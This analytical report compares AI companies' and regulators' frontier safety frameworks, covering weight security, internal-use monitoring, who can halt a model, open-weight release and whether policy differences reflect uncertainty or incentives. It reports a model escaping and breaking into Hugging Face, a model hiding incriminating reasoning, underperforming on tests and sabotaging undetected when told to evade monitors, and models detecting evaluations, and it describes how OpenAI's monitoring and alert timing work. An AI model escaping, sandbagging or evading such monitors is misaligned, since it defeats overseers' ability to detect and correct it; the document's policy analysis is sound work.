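In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its automated research threshold. It has since advised any developer in that position to meet SL4, but it no longer commits to that level itself. It also recommends that developers at this threshold protect against malicious insiders, including their own chief executives. It makes an exception for companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime, which needn't guard against theft by one another.

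OpenAI's framework describes its security controls in more detail than the attackers they are meant to stop. Staff get only the access their jobs require, more than one person approves changes to critical infrastructure, and a security team is on call at all hours. OpenAI's framework for regulators adds encrypted weights and screening of employees and contractors. An auditor can check whether a company has these controls, but a foreign intelligence service could still steal the weights of a company that has all of them.

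The EU Code requires a signatory to name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and to take into account its models' current and expected abilities. The signatory must then use the listed security measures or others that achieve the same goal. Because the Code sets no RAND security level, two companies with equally dangerous models could choose different goals, but each would have to explain its choice to the AI Office.

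### Models that only staff use

Companies often use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber skills, for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. The guide, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code all require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them.

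The guide proposes one kind of report that would satisfy all three. A company would write one whenever it gave staff a substantially more capable or riskier model, arguing that their use of it was safe. Details about insider threats would mainly go to regulators in confidence.

The timing is the best part of this proposal. By default, SB 53 requires a summary of risks from internal use every three months, so a company could use a model internally for six weeks and release it before the next summary was due. A report at the start of internal use would reach regulators while they could still ask questions before the release.

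The developers' frameworks cover internal use unevenly. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated High for biology needs safeguards against misuse only before external release, though its weights must be secured earlier. For a model rated High for cyberattacks, the company also needs safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. For a model rated High for self-improvement, the only specific requirement is security controls. This gap is strange because a model that speeds up AI research would be used mostly inside the company.

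OpenAI's framework for regulators covers internal use of models only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. It would not cover an employee who used a biology model to plan an attack, whereas the IAPS guide includes insider threats.

Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover certain internal models, including any that do large-scale research without human involvement. If staff started using such a model between reports, the next report must explain how the company decided to deploy it and whether that decision still looks reasonable. In 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. It also applies some protections during normal development, before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025).

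OpenAI's response to Astra went well beyond the general wording of its framework. OpenAI announced these internal measures on August 7, 2026:

- isolated environments for testing
- restricted access to networks and tools
- stronger encryption and protection of the weights
- monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, including in training and tests
- a pause on any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements

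Eleven days later, OpenAI explained how the monitoring worked. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. In the most serious cases, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Up to an hour could therefore pass between detection and a pause, which is a long time if an agent is breaking into another company.

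The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what the monitored model itself needs. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered riskiest. According to Constantin, it hadn't monitored the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

A good argument for monitoring every capable model by default is that a company that monitors only the models it already considers dangerous will miss the ones it has misjudged. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported that by November 18, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

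Monitoring may become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitors, it could underperform in tests and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being detected. Its ordinary behaviour was better than its predecessor's, but a company can't rely on monitoring alone to detect a model that is trying to hide something.

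OpenAI requires a model like Astra to pass alignment tests before staff can use it. The company also used other models to supervise Astra's training, the first time it had given models a significant role in supervising training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This lets supervision keep up with the amount of training, but the supervising models also need supervision.

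### Who can stop a model

Many developers have promised to stop work in some circumstances. Their promises differ most in who decides whether those circumstances apply and who can let the work continue.

| Guidance | When release must stop | When development must stop | Who can let it continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In certain competitive situations | In the same situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
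| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards are inadequate for a High or Critical model | A model is Critical and OpenAI hasn't specified the safeguards it needs | Chief executive or a deputy; the board can reverse the decision |
| Google | The safety case for a model at a misuse level is inadequate | Google may pause but doesn't have to | Google's internal governance bodies |
| EU Code | The risk is unacceptable | The risk is unacceptable | The company, if it can justify the risk to the AI Office |
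| California's SB 53 | The company's framework requires it | The company's framework requires it | The company, within the terms of its framework |
| NIST framework | Catastrophic risks are present, or severe harm is occurring or imminent | The same conditions | The company |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management rejects the remaining risk | Management rejects the remaining risk | Management |

The safety institutes aren't in the table because they can't stop anything.

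Suppose the biology model still has 11 points of uplift after its developer adds a safety margin, and the developer's limit is 10. A signatory to the EU Code would have to stop developing, releasing and using the model until it had reduced the risk. OpenAI would hold back a model at its High level if it considered the safeguards inadequate, but staff could keep working on it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve the release if they explained why the benefits justified the risk. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a manager could sign a form accepting the extra point if the company's criteria allowed exceptions.

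For Critical models, OpenAI sets the safeguard standard for ending a halt and decides whether its own safeguards meet that standard. On September 1, it published a general standard for Astra that required safeguards to robustly prevent attackers from using the model against well-protected critical systems, and to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. In the same post, it announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

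Outsiders therefore had no chance to comment on the standard before OpenAI applied it. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but it hadn't finished the update when it classified Astra. Its Safety Advisory Group couldn't have blocked the release, because the company's leaders can make decisions without the group's participation.

A requirement to halt is also weaker when the company bound by it can rewrite it. Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company had always been able to revise its policy. The EU Code has less of this weakness because a signatory that abandons the Code still has to meet the legal duties behind it.

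In April 2026 Anthropic added an explicit statement that it may pause even when its policy doesn't require it to. Anthropic therefore can't excuse a failure to pause by saying that the policy didn't require it, but the statement doesn't specify when the company would pause.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This would be stricter than most current rules, which let a company proceed unless there is a reason to stop. The post also calls for investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI was still turning the proposal into a framework, and it acknowledged that safety arguments for training would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

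Two months later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed capability limits that could stop development even if nobody had found a specific route to harm.

### When anyone can download the model

All these rules are harder to apply to open-weight models. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy on their own computer, and most of the protections against misuse stop working.

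| Protection | What happens after open release |
|---|---|
| Classifiers | Users can run the model without them |
| Vetted access | Anyone can get a copy |
| Monitoring and bans | The developer can't see private use or ban anyone from it |
| Training the model to refuse | It remains in the weights, but further training can weaken it |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | The gap remains, but users may be able to fill it |
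| Withdrawing the model | The developer can't recall copies |

None of the documents bans open release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts publishing a model's weights as a significant change that can require new tests, and those tests should include the extra training that attackers could do. This is the right approach because users can modify a published model. OpenAI also lists releasing weights among the kinds of access that a company might grant to only some users.

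Anthropic's policy has no special rule for open weights, but a company that published the biology model's weights couldn't keep its promise to maintain filters and access controls on that model. It also couldn't easily argue that attackers would gain little from stealing the weights while it was giving them away.

The EU Code suggests keeping the weights private at first as one way to introduce a model in stages. Signatories must also consider how they will distribute a model when choosing its safeguards. Their duty to protect the weights ends once they publish them, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one already available for download. Exempting less capable models is practical because thieves would gain little from stealing them, but it means that a dangerous open release can lower the security of other companies' models too. The EU AI Act excuses some open models from certain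 paperwork, but not those with systemic risk.

The biology model shows how much open release can change the result. Its uplift was eight points with filters and 14 without them. A three-point margin for better elicitation raises the unfiltered figure to 17. A developer with a ten-point limit couldn't publish the weights at either 14 or 17. The rival with a 20-point limit could, unless further training by users might add more than another three points.

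Open release lets researchers study a model without its developer's permission and lets businesses use it without sending private data to another company. But if the developer finds a mistake in its risk assessment after release, it can't add a filter or withdraw the model, so an open release needs a larger safety margin than a hosted one.

Open-weight models also limit how long the protections on closed models remain useful. In recent tests, the British institute found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills. If that gap holds, an open-weight model as capable as Astra could appear between January and April 2027, and OpenAI's limits on Astra would then provide much less protection.

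## Which differences come from genuine uncertainty

The wording of a document rarely shows whether its author was unsure of the evidence or wanted to avoid an expensive promise. OpenAI, for example, could have left RAND security levels out of its framework for either reason. Comparing several documents, or versions of the same one, can help distinguish the two.

### Four tests for telling uncertainty from incentive

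| Test | If uncertainty is the cause | If incentive is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Measurement:** do documents differ most where measurement is weakest? | Authors mostly agree where the data are good | Authors also differ where the data are good |
| **Revision:** do revisions tighten as often as they loosen? | Changes go both ways as evidence comes in | Changes mostly make life easier for the author |
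| **Consistency:** does one author give the same answer for different purposes? | The same evidence leads to the same answer | The answer changes with the audience |
| **Beneficiary:** does the lenient choice favour its author? | Authors with nothing to gain are just as lenient | The authors who gain from leniency are the lenient ones |

Each test can mislead. Weak measurement gives a self-interested author more room to pick a convenient answer, so a document can pass the measurement test for a bad reason. Revisions can all loosen a policy for good reason if the first version was too strict. Most AI policies have had few major revisions, so a run of loosenings could also be chance. If tightening and loosening were equally likely, two loosenings in a row would happen one time in four, and six in a row one time in 64. An author may also have a good reason to define harm differently for regulators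 and for engineers. Caution can also be profitable, for example if it attracts government customers.

### Trying the tests on breast cancer screening

Medicine is a good field for trying these tests because guideline panels publish their evidence and other researchers study the panels. One long-running dispute is about when women at average risk of breast cancer should start having mammograms.

In *Breast Cancer* (2024), the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel, recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. Its 2016 advice left the decision to each woman until she was 50. A month after the new American advice, the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care published a draft, *Breast Cancer (Update)* (2024), which suggested not systematically screening women in their forties, though any who wanted a mammogram after hearing the benefits and harms should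 get one. One of the three reviews behind the Canadian draft summarised the USPSTF's review. The advocacy group Dense Breasts Canada reports that the Canadian panel was suspended in March 2025, so the draft may never become final.

The American College of Physicians (ACP) took a position closer to the Canadians' in *Screening for Breast Cancer in Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Adult Females* (2026). It advises doctors to discuss screening with women in their forties and to start routine screening at 50. The three panels therefore gave two different answers from overlapping evidence. The ACP also drew on systematic reviews that the USPSTF had used, along with Canadian and European ones, according to NEJM Clinician's *New ACP breast cancer screening recommendations*.

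The measurement test explains much of this. The USPSTF reports how many women died of breast cancer in trials of screening, relative to women without screening:

| Age | Relative risk of dying of breast cancer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 39–49 | 0.92 | 0.75–1.02 |
| 50–59 | 0.86 | 0.68–0.97 |
| 60–69 | 0.67 | 0.54–0.83 |
| 70–74 | 0.80 | 0.51–1.28 |

A relative risk of 0.92 means 8% fewer deaths. The panels agree about women aged 50 to 69, for whom the confidence intervals exclude 1 (no effect). They disagree about women in their forties, for whom the interval just includes 1. Weak evidence can lead to disagreement, but it doesn't always. The result for ages 70 to 74 is the least precise, yet all three panels favour screening at those ages.

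The panels also judged the size of the benefit differently. The USPSTF found no trials that compared starting ages, so it relied partly on computer models, which estimated that starting at 40 instead of 50 would prevent 1.3 more breast cancer deaths per 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening. The Canadian panel treated one death per 1,000 women over ten years as the smallest benefit that would matter, and estimated that screening women in their forties would prevent 0.13 deaths from all causes per 1,000. The panels used different time periods, and both are reasonable.

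The beneficiary test gives a more awkward result. *Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines* (Norris, Burda and colleagues, 2012) compared 12 guidelines on screening women in their forties. Five of the eight that recommended routine screening had a radiologist among the authors, and none of the other four did. Radiologists read mammograms, so more screening means more work for them. Their professional bodies still favour starting early. When the American College of Physicians kept its starting age at 50, the American College of Radiology and Society of Breast Imaging called the advice a step backward that might lead to more deaths.

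However, twelve guidelines are too few to prove much. The odds of recommending routine screening were about six times higher with a radiologist on the panel, but the 95% interval ran from 0.57 to infinity. Company payments seem a poor explanation in this field, since *Financial conflicts of interest among authors* reports a median total payment of $0 across breast imaging guidelines. But that figure wouldn't include what radiologists earn from screening itself, and it wouldn't reflect the sincere belief in screening that someone may hold after a career spent finding tumours early.

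The best evidence on whether financial conflicts affect guidance comes from pooled studies across medicine. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, BMJ, 2020) compared documents whose authors had financial conflicts with documents whose authors had none. Guidelines with conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to favour a drug or device (95% interval 0.93 to 1.69). If 50 of 100 guidelines without conflicts recommended a drug, about 63 of 100 with conflicts would, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 85.

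Adding advisory reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews left the ratio at 1.26 and narrowed the interval to 1.09–1.44. That is fairly good evidence of a link, though 15 of the 21 studies might have compared documents that differed in other ways, such as the drugs they covered. Financial interests probably shift advice somewhat, but a ratio of 1.26 is not enough to conclude that a particular conflicted panel is wrong.

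An honest process for revising medical advice should strengthen support for some treatments and weaken it for others, and both do happen. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023) describes an example of each. Activated protein C, a drug for septic shock, lost support when evidence showed more bleeding and no fewer deaths. A class of heart failure drugs gained support from new trials, but too late for a 2021 European guideline to recommend them to one group of patients.

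### Separating the evidence from the advice

Many medical panels use a system called GRADE, which makes it easier to see what they disagree about. A panel first rates its certainty in the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low, and the panel then adjusts the rating for problems such as bias, imprecision or studies that contradict each other. Separately, the panel decides whether its recommendation is strong, meaning that nearly all well-informed patients would choose it, or weak, meaning that a sizeable minority would not. The Canadian panel based its suggestion about women in their forties on evidence of very low certainty and labelled it "conditional", which is equivalent to weak.

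A strong recommendation normally needs good evidence, but GRADE allows exceptions, including when the benefit is uncertain and the potential harm catastrophic. Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*. European cardiologists strongly advised against combining two kinds of blood-thinning drug in patients with chronic arterial disease, even though the evidence linking the combination to serious bleeding was low quality.

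Panels can abuse these exceptions. Yao and colleagues counted 232 strong recommendations based on weak evidence in guidelines from two American heart organisations, and only 26 fitted any of GRADE's exceptions. The organisations also did poorly on something close to the consistency test. A label shouldn't make weak evidence more persuasive, but when the evidence was weak, they made strong recommendations 58% of the time if they labelled the advice "consensus based" and 38% of the time if they labelled it "evidence based". The two groups of recommendations covered different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

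AI guidance has no common equivalent of GRADE. When a developer says a model is below a threshold, readers often can't tell whether the evidence was strong or the developer was willing to accept more doubt.

### What happened when novices used the models

The most direct evidence on biological risk comes from uplift studies with people, and two of these had very different results with the same generation of models. In both, some novices could use chatbots such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, while the others could use only the internet, without AI.

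| | Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Tasks | Five kinds of hands-on laboratory work | Eight sets of problems on a computer |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
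| Main result | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Range for the size of the effect | 0.74 to 2.62 times the success rate on a typical task | 2.63 to 6.87 times the accuracy |

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned the participants, registered their main outcome in advance and kept the people who judged the results from knowing who had used AI. The tasks stood in for the steps of producing a virus. Only four people with AI and five without completed the core sequence, so the trial provided little evidence about that outcome. The team pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range that includes no effect. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps, even when they didn't finish.

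In Zhang and colleagues' study, by contrast, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little trouble getting potentially dangerous information.

The studies conflict less than their results seem to, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. A leading model had already outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical troubleshooting. But a novice may not notice when a model is wrong or know what to ask next, and the models in the laboratory trial often suggested the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, presumably because a technique is easier to copy after watching it.

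Neither study tests the whole path to real-world harm. Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and set the tasks separately, so their participants never had to obtain materials, build a facility or carry out a whole project, which made the trial easier than a real attack. But a determined group could practise for longer than eight weeks and get better at using the models. The team warns against treating its result as a worst case.

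The beneficiary test doesn't help much here, because each result suits somebody. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members would welcome evidence of low uplift, helped fund the laboratory trial. It advised on the trial's design but had no authority over it. The other study came mainly from researchers at Scale AI, which sells evaluations, and SecureBio, which works on preventing biological threats. High uplift makes both kinds of work look more urgent.

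### How wide the range of honest answers is

Suppose the developer with a 10-point uplift limit and its rival with a 20-point limit both apply their limits to the laboratory trial's results. On the core sequence, uplift was slightly negative, so both would pass the model. On cell culture, which means keeping living cells healthy over several rounds of growth, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. That uplift of 13.5 points exceeds the first developer's limit, so only the rival would pass the model.

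Sampling error makes this worse. With groups of this size, the 95% range around 13.5 points runs from about −2 to 29, so the data are compatible with no uplift, a result between the two limits, or a result above both. Narrowing the range to five points either way would have required about 710 people in each group, more than nine times as many as in this trial, which was already the largest public trial of its kind.

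Experts were also unsure how much AI would help. When planning the trial, the team assumed that 40.4% of people with AI and 18.8% without it would finish the core sequence. Specialists and skilled forecasters in a companion survey predicted 27% and 12%. All of these figures were far too high, and it is hard to explain that by anyone's incentives. Both studies used models from mid-2025, so they don't show how much the models of December 2026 would help.

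### Abilities that testers can miss

A model can become more useful after release without any change to its weights, because people learn to use it better. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices left much of the models' ability unused. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Better tools could close part of that gap. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that improvements increasingly came from techniques applied after initial training, such as giving a model more computing power to work on an answer.

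Test results also depend on the number of attempts. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that skilled attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time in ten tries. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%. A tester who tried once would therefore usually conclude that the safeguard worked, even though an attacker who kept trying would probably get past it.

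Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose a model behaves well in all 500 test cases. Ordinary statistics would put its true rate of bad behaviour below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. But if the model suspected a test in 480 of those cases, and its behaviour in them is no guide to real use, only 20 cases count and the rate could be as high as 14%. This is the pessimistic extreme, since a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. Testers don't know how often that happens, and a model may not express its suspicions.

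This problem affects tests for loss of control most directly, because they are meant to show what a model would do when nobody is checking. It could also affect tests of dangerous skills if a model deliberately underperformed.

### Which AI disagreements weak measurement can explain

If uncertainty explains the differences, developers should agree more on risks that are easier to measure. Their frontier documents partly fit this pattern. Researchers have examined biological uplift in studies with human participants, and the developers' lower biology thresholds look fairly similar. Loss of control is much harder to measure, and developers differ on whether to set a threshold for it at all.

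Cyberattacks are an exception to this pattern. OpenAI has a cyber threshold and Anthropic doesn't, but weak measurement is a poor explanation for that difference because testers can check directly whether an attack works, as OpenAI did before it rated Astra Critical.

Organizations that don't sell models are often vague too, which is evidence that uncertainty is a cause. NIST sets no limit on uplift, and the international network of safety institutes left uplift studies out of its first joint guidance. The institutes have their own interests, though, since some rely on developers' goodwill for access. But Raman, Madkour and colleagues at Berkeley had the same poor data and still proposed thresholds, with a margin for error. Uncertainty therefore better explains why two bodies would choose different numbers than why a developer publishes none.

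### What a "cannot rule out" decision does

Anthropic had to act on this kind of evidence in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections. It had ruled out that earlier models crossed the biological weapons threshold, but decided it could no longer do so for this one. It added the stronger filters and security as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold.

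Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials contributed to the decision, having found that the model gave novices notable help with planning how to acquire biological weapons. They also criticise earlier uplift studies as extremely small, some with only 8 to 10 participants. In GRADE's terms, Anthropic took a strong measure on low-certainty evidence because the possible harm was catastrophic. Medicine allows that exception, and this case seems to fit it well.

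The laboratory trial began the following month, with Claude Opus 4 among its models, and found no significant difference in its main outcome. The trial tested practical skill and skipped acquisition, whereas Anthropic had tested planning and acquisition, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong. Even with both results, a careful company could have said that it couldn't rule out serious help.

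A precautionary rule like this, which OpenAI also followed with Astra, makes the developer bear the financial cost of uncertainty from poor tests. Better tests might save it money, so it has a reason to improve them. But the rule can also lead developers to apply protections to many harmless models, blocking legitimate research.

Its other weakness is that it can't be used to compare models once testers can't rule out danger for any of them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar decisions in 2025, and after that the public could learn little from "we cannot rule it out" about whether one company's model was more dangerous than another's.

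### Why two honest bodies can draw different lines

Even two bodies that agree on the evidence may disagree about what to do. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C the cost of protecting a model that turns out to be safe, and M the cost of failing to protect one that turns out to be dangerous. Protecting the model is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + M)

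Suppose two bodies read the uplift studies and both estimate a 5% chance that a model is dangerous. One thinks that missing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as adding filters to a safe one, so it requires filters whenever the chance is above about 1%. The other thinks it would be ten times as bad, so it requires them only above about 9%. The first therefore requires filters for this model and the second doesn't, although neither has misread the studies.

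They could also disagree about p, the probability of serious uplift. A body that gives more weight to the computer tasks will put it higher than one that trusts only laboratory work. Larger trials should narrow that disagreement, but they won't settle how bad a missed danger would be compared with an unnecessary filter. The breast cancer panels had decades of trials and used some of the same reviews, and they still gave different advice.

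AI developers and regulators could adopt GRADE's solution by publishing separate judgements of how likely a model is to be dangerous and how much doubt they are willing to accept. A developer that treated a missed danger as only ten times as bad as an unneeded filter would then have to defend that number in public. Developers should have to do this because they pay for the filter, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a missed danger.

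## Which differences come from incentives

Developers pay for safeguards while the public bears most of the harm, so a developer has a financial reason to leave some risks off its list. OpenAI, for example, has two lists. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy, doesn't track harmful manipulation, but its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU law, includes it.

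### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Until April 2025, OpenAI assessed before release whether its models could persuade or manipulate people, for example to swing an election. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) says the company planned to rely instead on terms of service that restrict political campaigning and on monitoring after release. Before the update, OpenAI had also said it wouldn't release any model above "medium" risk, which could have prevented it from selling a very persuasive model.

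OpenAI says persuasion doesn't meet its criteria for tracked dangers, which require harm to be severe and either sudden or impossible to remedy. The exclusion follows from the criteria, since propaganda usually works slowly and does a different kind of damage. But OpenAI introduced the criteria in the same revision that removed persuasion, and it doesn't say which of them persuasion fails.

The document for regulators defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks in that document, but says it is still at an early stage with manipulation. It sets no tiers for manipulation and argues that monitoring suits many manipulation risks better than tests before release.

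This argument has some merit. Suppose a propagandist uses a model to write 5,000 short posts about a local election and publishes them from 5,000 accounts. Any one post could be an ordinary voter's opinion, so testing answers one at a time would reveal nothing wrong, but monitoring could show that one customer was producing all of them. An anonymous safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that manipulation is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer risk than a chemical or biological attack.

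Manipulation is hard to test, but Google DeepMind (2026) has tested it on human participants. Its researchers measured people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to a model explicitly told to steer them, a model not explicitly told to, or a comparison without AI, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour again. This is an uplift study that measures changes in opinion instead of performance on laboratory tasks. It can't show whether a campaign would swing an election, but biology trials have a similar limitation, since none has tested a whole attack.

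OpenAI also uses both tests and monitoring for biological weapons, so the value of monitoring is a weak reason for skipping the tests.

### The same risk in other companies' documents

| Document | Date | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Dropped |
| EU Code | July 2025 | Compulsory |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Added September 2025 | An exploratory critical level |
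| Anthropic's compliance framework | December 2025 | Listed, at least by July 2026 |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Listed, without tiers |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | July 2026 | No threshold |

The law seems to explain most of this pattern. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared the companies' lists of risks, and manipulation was on Google DeepMind's but not on OpenAI's. Google DeepMind had added it two months after the final EU Code made it compulsory. METR (2025), which has no model to sell, wrote an example framework based on the Code that includes manipulation among its four main risks.

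Anthropic's compliance framework provides similar evidence. Anthropic announced the framework in a December 2025 post about California's SB 53, and listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control as risks it covered. By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the framework as covering harmful manipulation too. The company may have added this risk for the EU, or may have left it out of the announcement.

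Different purposes adequately explain many of these gaps. Anthropic says it wants its scaling policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, rather than expand to cover every legal obligation. Since it reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats, it has a consistent reason to leave out election interference.

The same explanation works less well for loss of control at OpenAI. The Preparedness Framework treats that risk as a research topic because the company thought it was too early to set thresholds. A year later, OpenAI's document for regulators set out three tiers for the risk. At the second, a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, and at the third, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls most of this exploratory, and it had done another year of research by then, but it still managed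 to write down levels once a law required them.

Google did much the same for manipulation, setting its level at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough to add severe expected harm. It admits that the research is young and the level may change. OpenAI could have published something equally tentative, so it seems to have left out the missing tiers by choice rather than because the science made them impossible to define. However, its public document only summarizes what the AI Office receives, and the full version may contain more.

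### Which promises the law can reach

Having two documents also affects which promises a regulator can enforce. Under SB 53, a large developer can be liable for breaking its published framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework as the relevant document, and Anthropic names its compliance framework. A promise made only in a voluntary policy is probably harder to enforce.

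In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the document for regulators, OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it doesn't repeat the promise to halt development.

Anthropic welcomed SB 53 partly because the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices as competition intensified. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. California had little basis under the law to object, because the promise was part of a voluntary policy and Anthropic dropped it openly.

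Developers can reasonably keep a compliance framework separate from their own safety policy, because a legal document should be stable and precise, while researchers need to revise their policy as they learn. But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's team, argues that separate compliance frameworks weren't necessary, and tentatively welcomes Google's decision not to write one. A single document makes it harder for a company to promise the public more than the regulator can enforce, but it might also lead the company's lawyers to remove the most ambitious promises.

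### The competitor clauses, line by line

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A rival's High or Critical model lacks comparable safeguards | Anthropic has a clear lead, or rivals have strong or better safeguards | Similar public models have weaker protections |
| Effect on safeguards | Can lower them | Can raise them | Can lower them |
| Evidence | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" the situation | "Clear" or "strong" evidence | Google's own assessment |
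| Limit | No meaningful increase in overall risk, and more protection than the rival | Any delay for a lead ends when the lead does | The remaining risk must be acceptable |
| Public notice | OpenAI must acknowledge the change | Risk Reports must explain any reliance on marginal risk when industry-wide risk is high | None required |

OpenAI's clause drew the most criticism when it appeared. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure, not safety, governs OpenAI's decisions. The clause limits OpenAI more than his criticism suggests, because it requires the company to stay more protective than the rival and share information to prove it.

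However, a rival's weaker safeguards can still influence how far OpenAI lowers its own. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 40%. If anyone can use the rival's model, weakening OpenAI's filters to 50% might add little to overall risk, and they would still be stronger than the rival's. Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. This could lead to the same result, and that part of the framework requires no public acknowledgement.

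Google's wording is looser. It counts rivals' weak protections in its favour when it judges misuse risk. It can also consider its security adequate if it matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. If every company did this, they could all settle at the same low level. Google doesn't list rivals' protections as a factor in judging safeguards against models that speed up AI research. This is sensible because a rival's carelessness doesn't make Google's own model easier to control.

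Anthropic's commitments do the opposite. If it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all relevant competitors can make such arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed them, again delaying if necessary. It also promises to try to match a single rival's better safeguard, but that promise doesn't require a delay.

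The second commitment is hard to trigger because it applies only if "all" relevant competitors show strong safeguards, so a single secretive rival can release Anthropic from it. If Anthropic had five relevant competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of showing strong safeguards, the chance that all five would do so would be 0.8^5, or about 33%.

The EU Code has no equivalent clause, so it is the hardest of these documents for a company to follow alone while its rivals sell elsewhere.

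### A small example of the race

Suppose two companies are about to launch equally good models. Each earns 10 if both finish their safeguards first. A company that launches early takes 4 from a careful rival, but each early launch costs both companies 3 through accidents, lawsuits and public distrust. The first company's earnings are then:

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 |
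| Company rushes | 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 | 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns 1 more by rushing. The rival faces the same choice, so both rush and earn 4 each, though they would have earned 10 each if both had been careful. Their rushing also harms everyone else. Anthropic cites this collective action problem.

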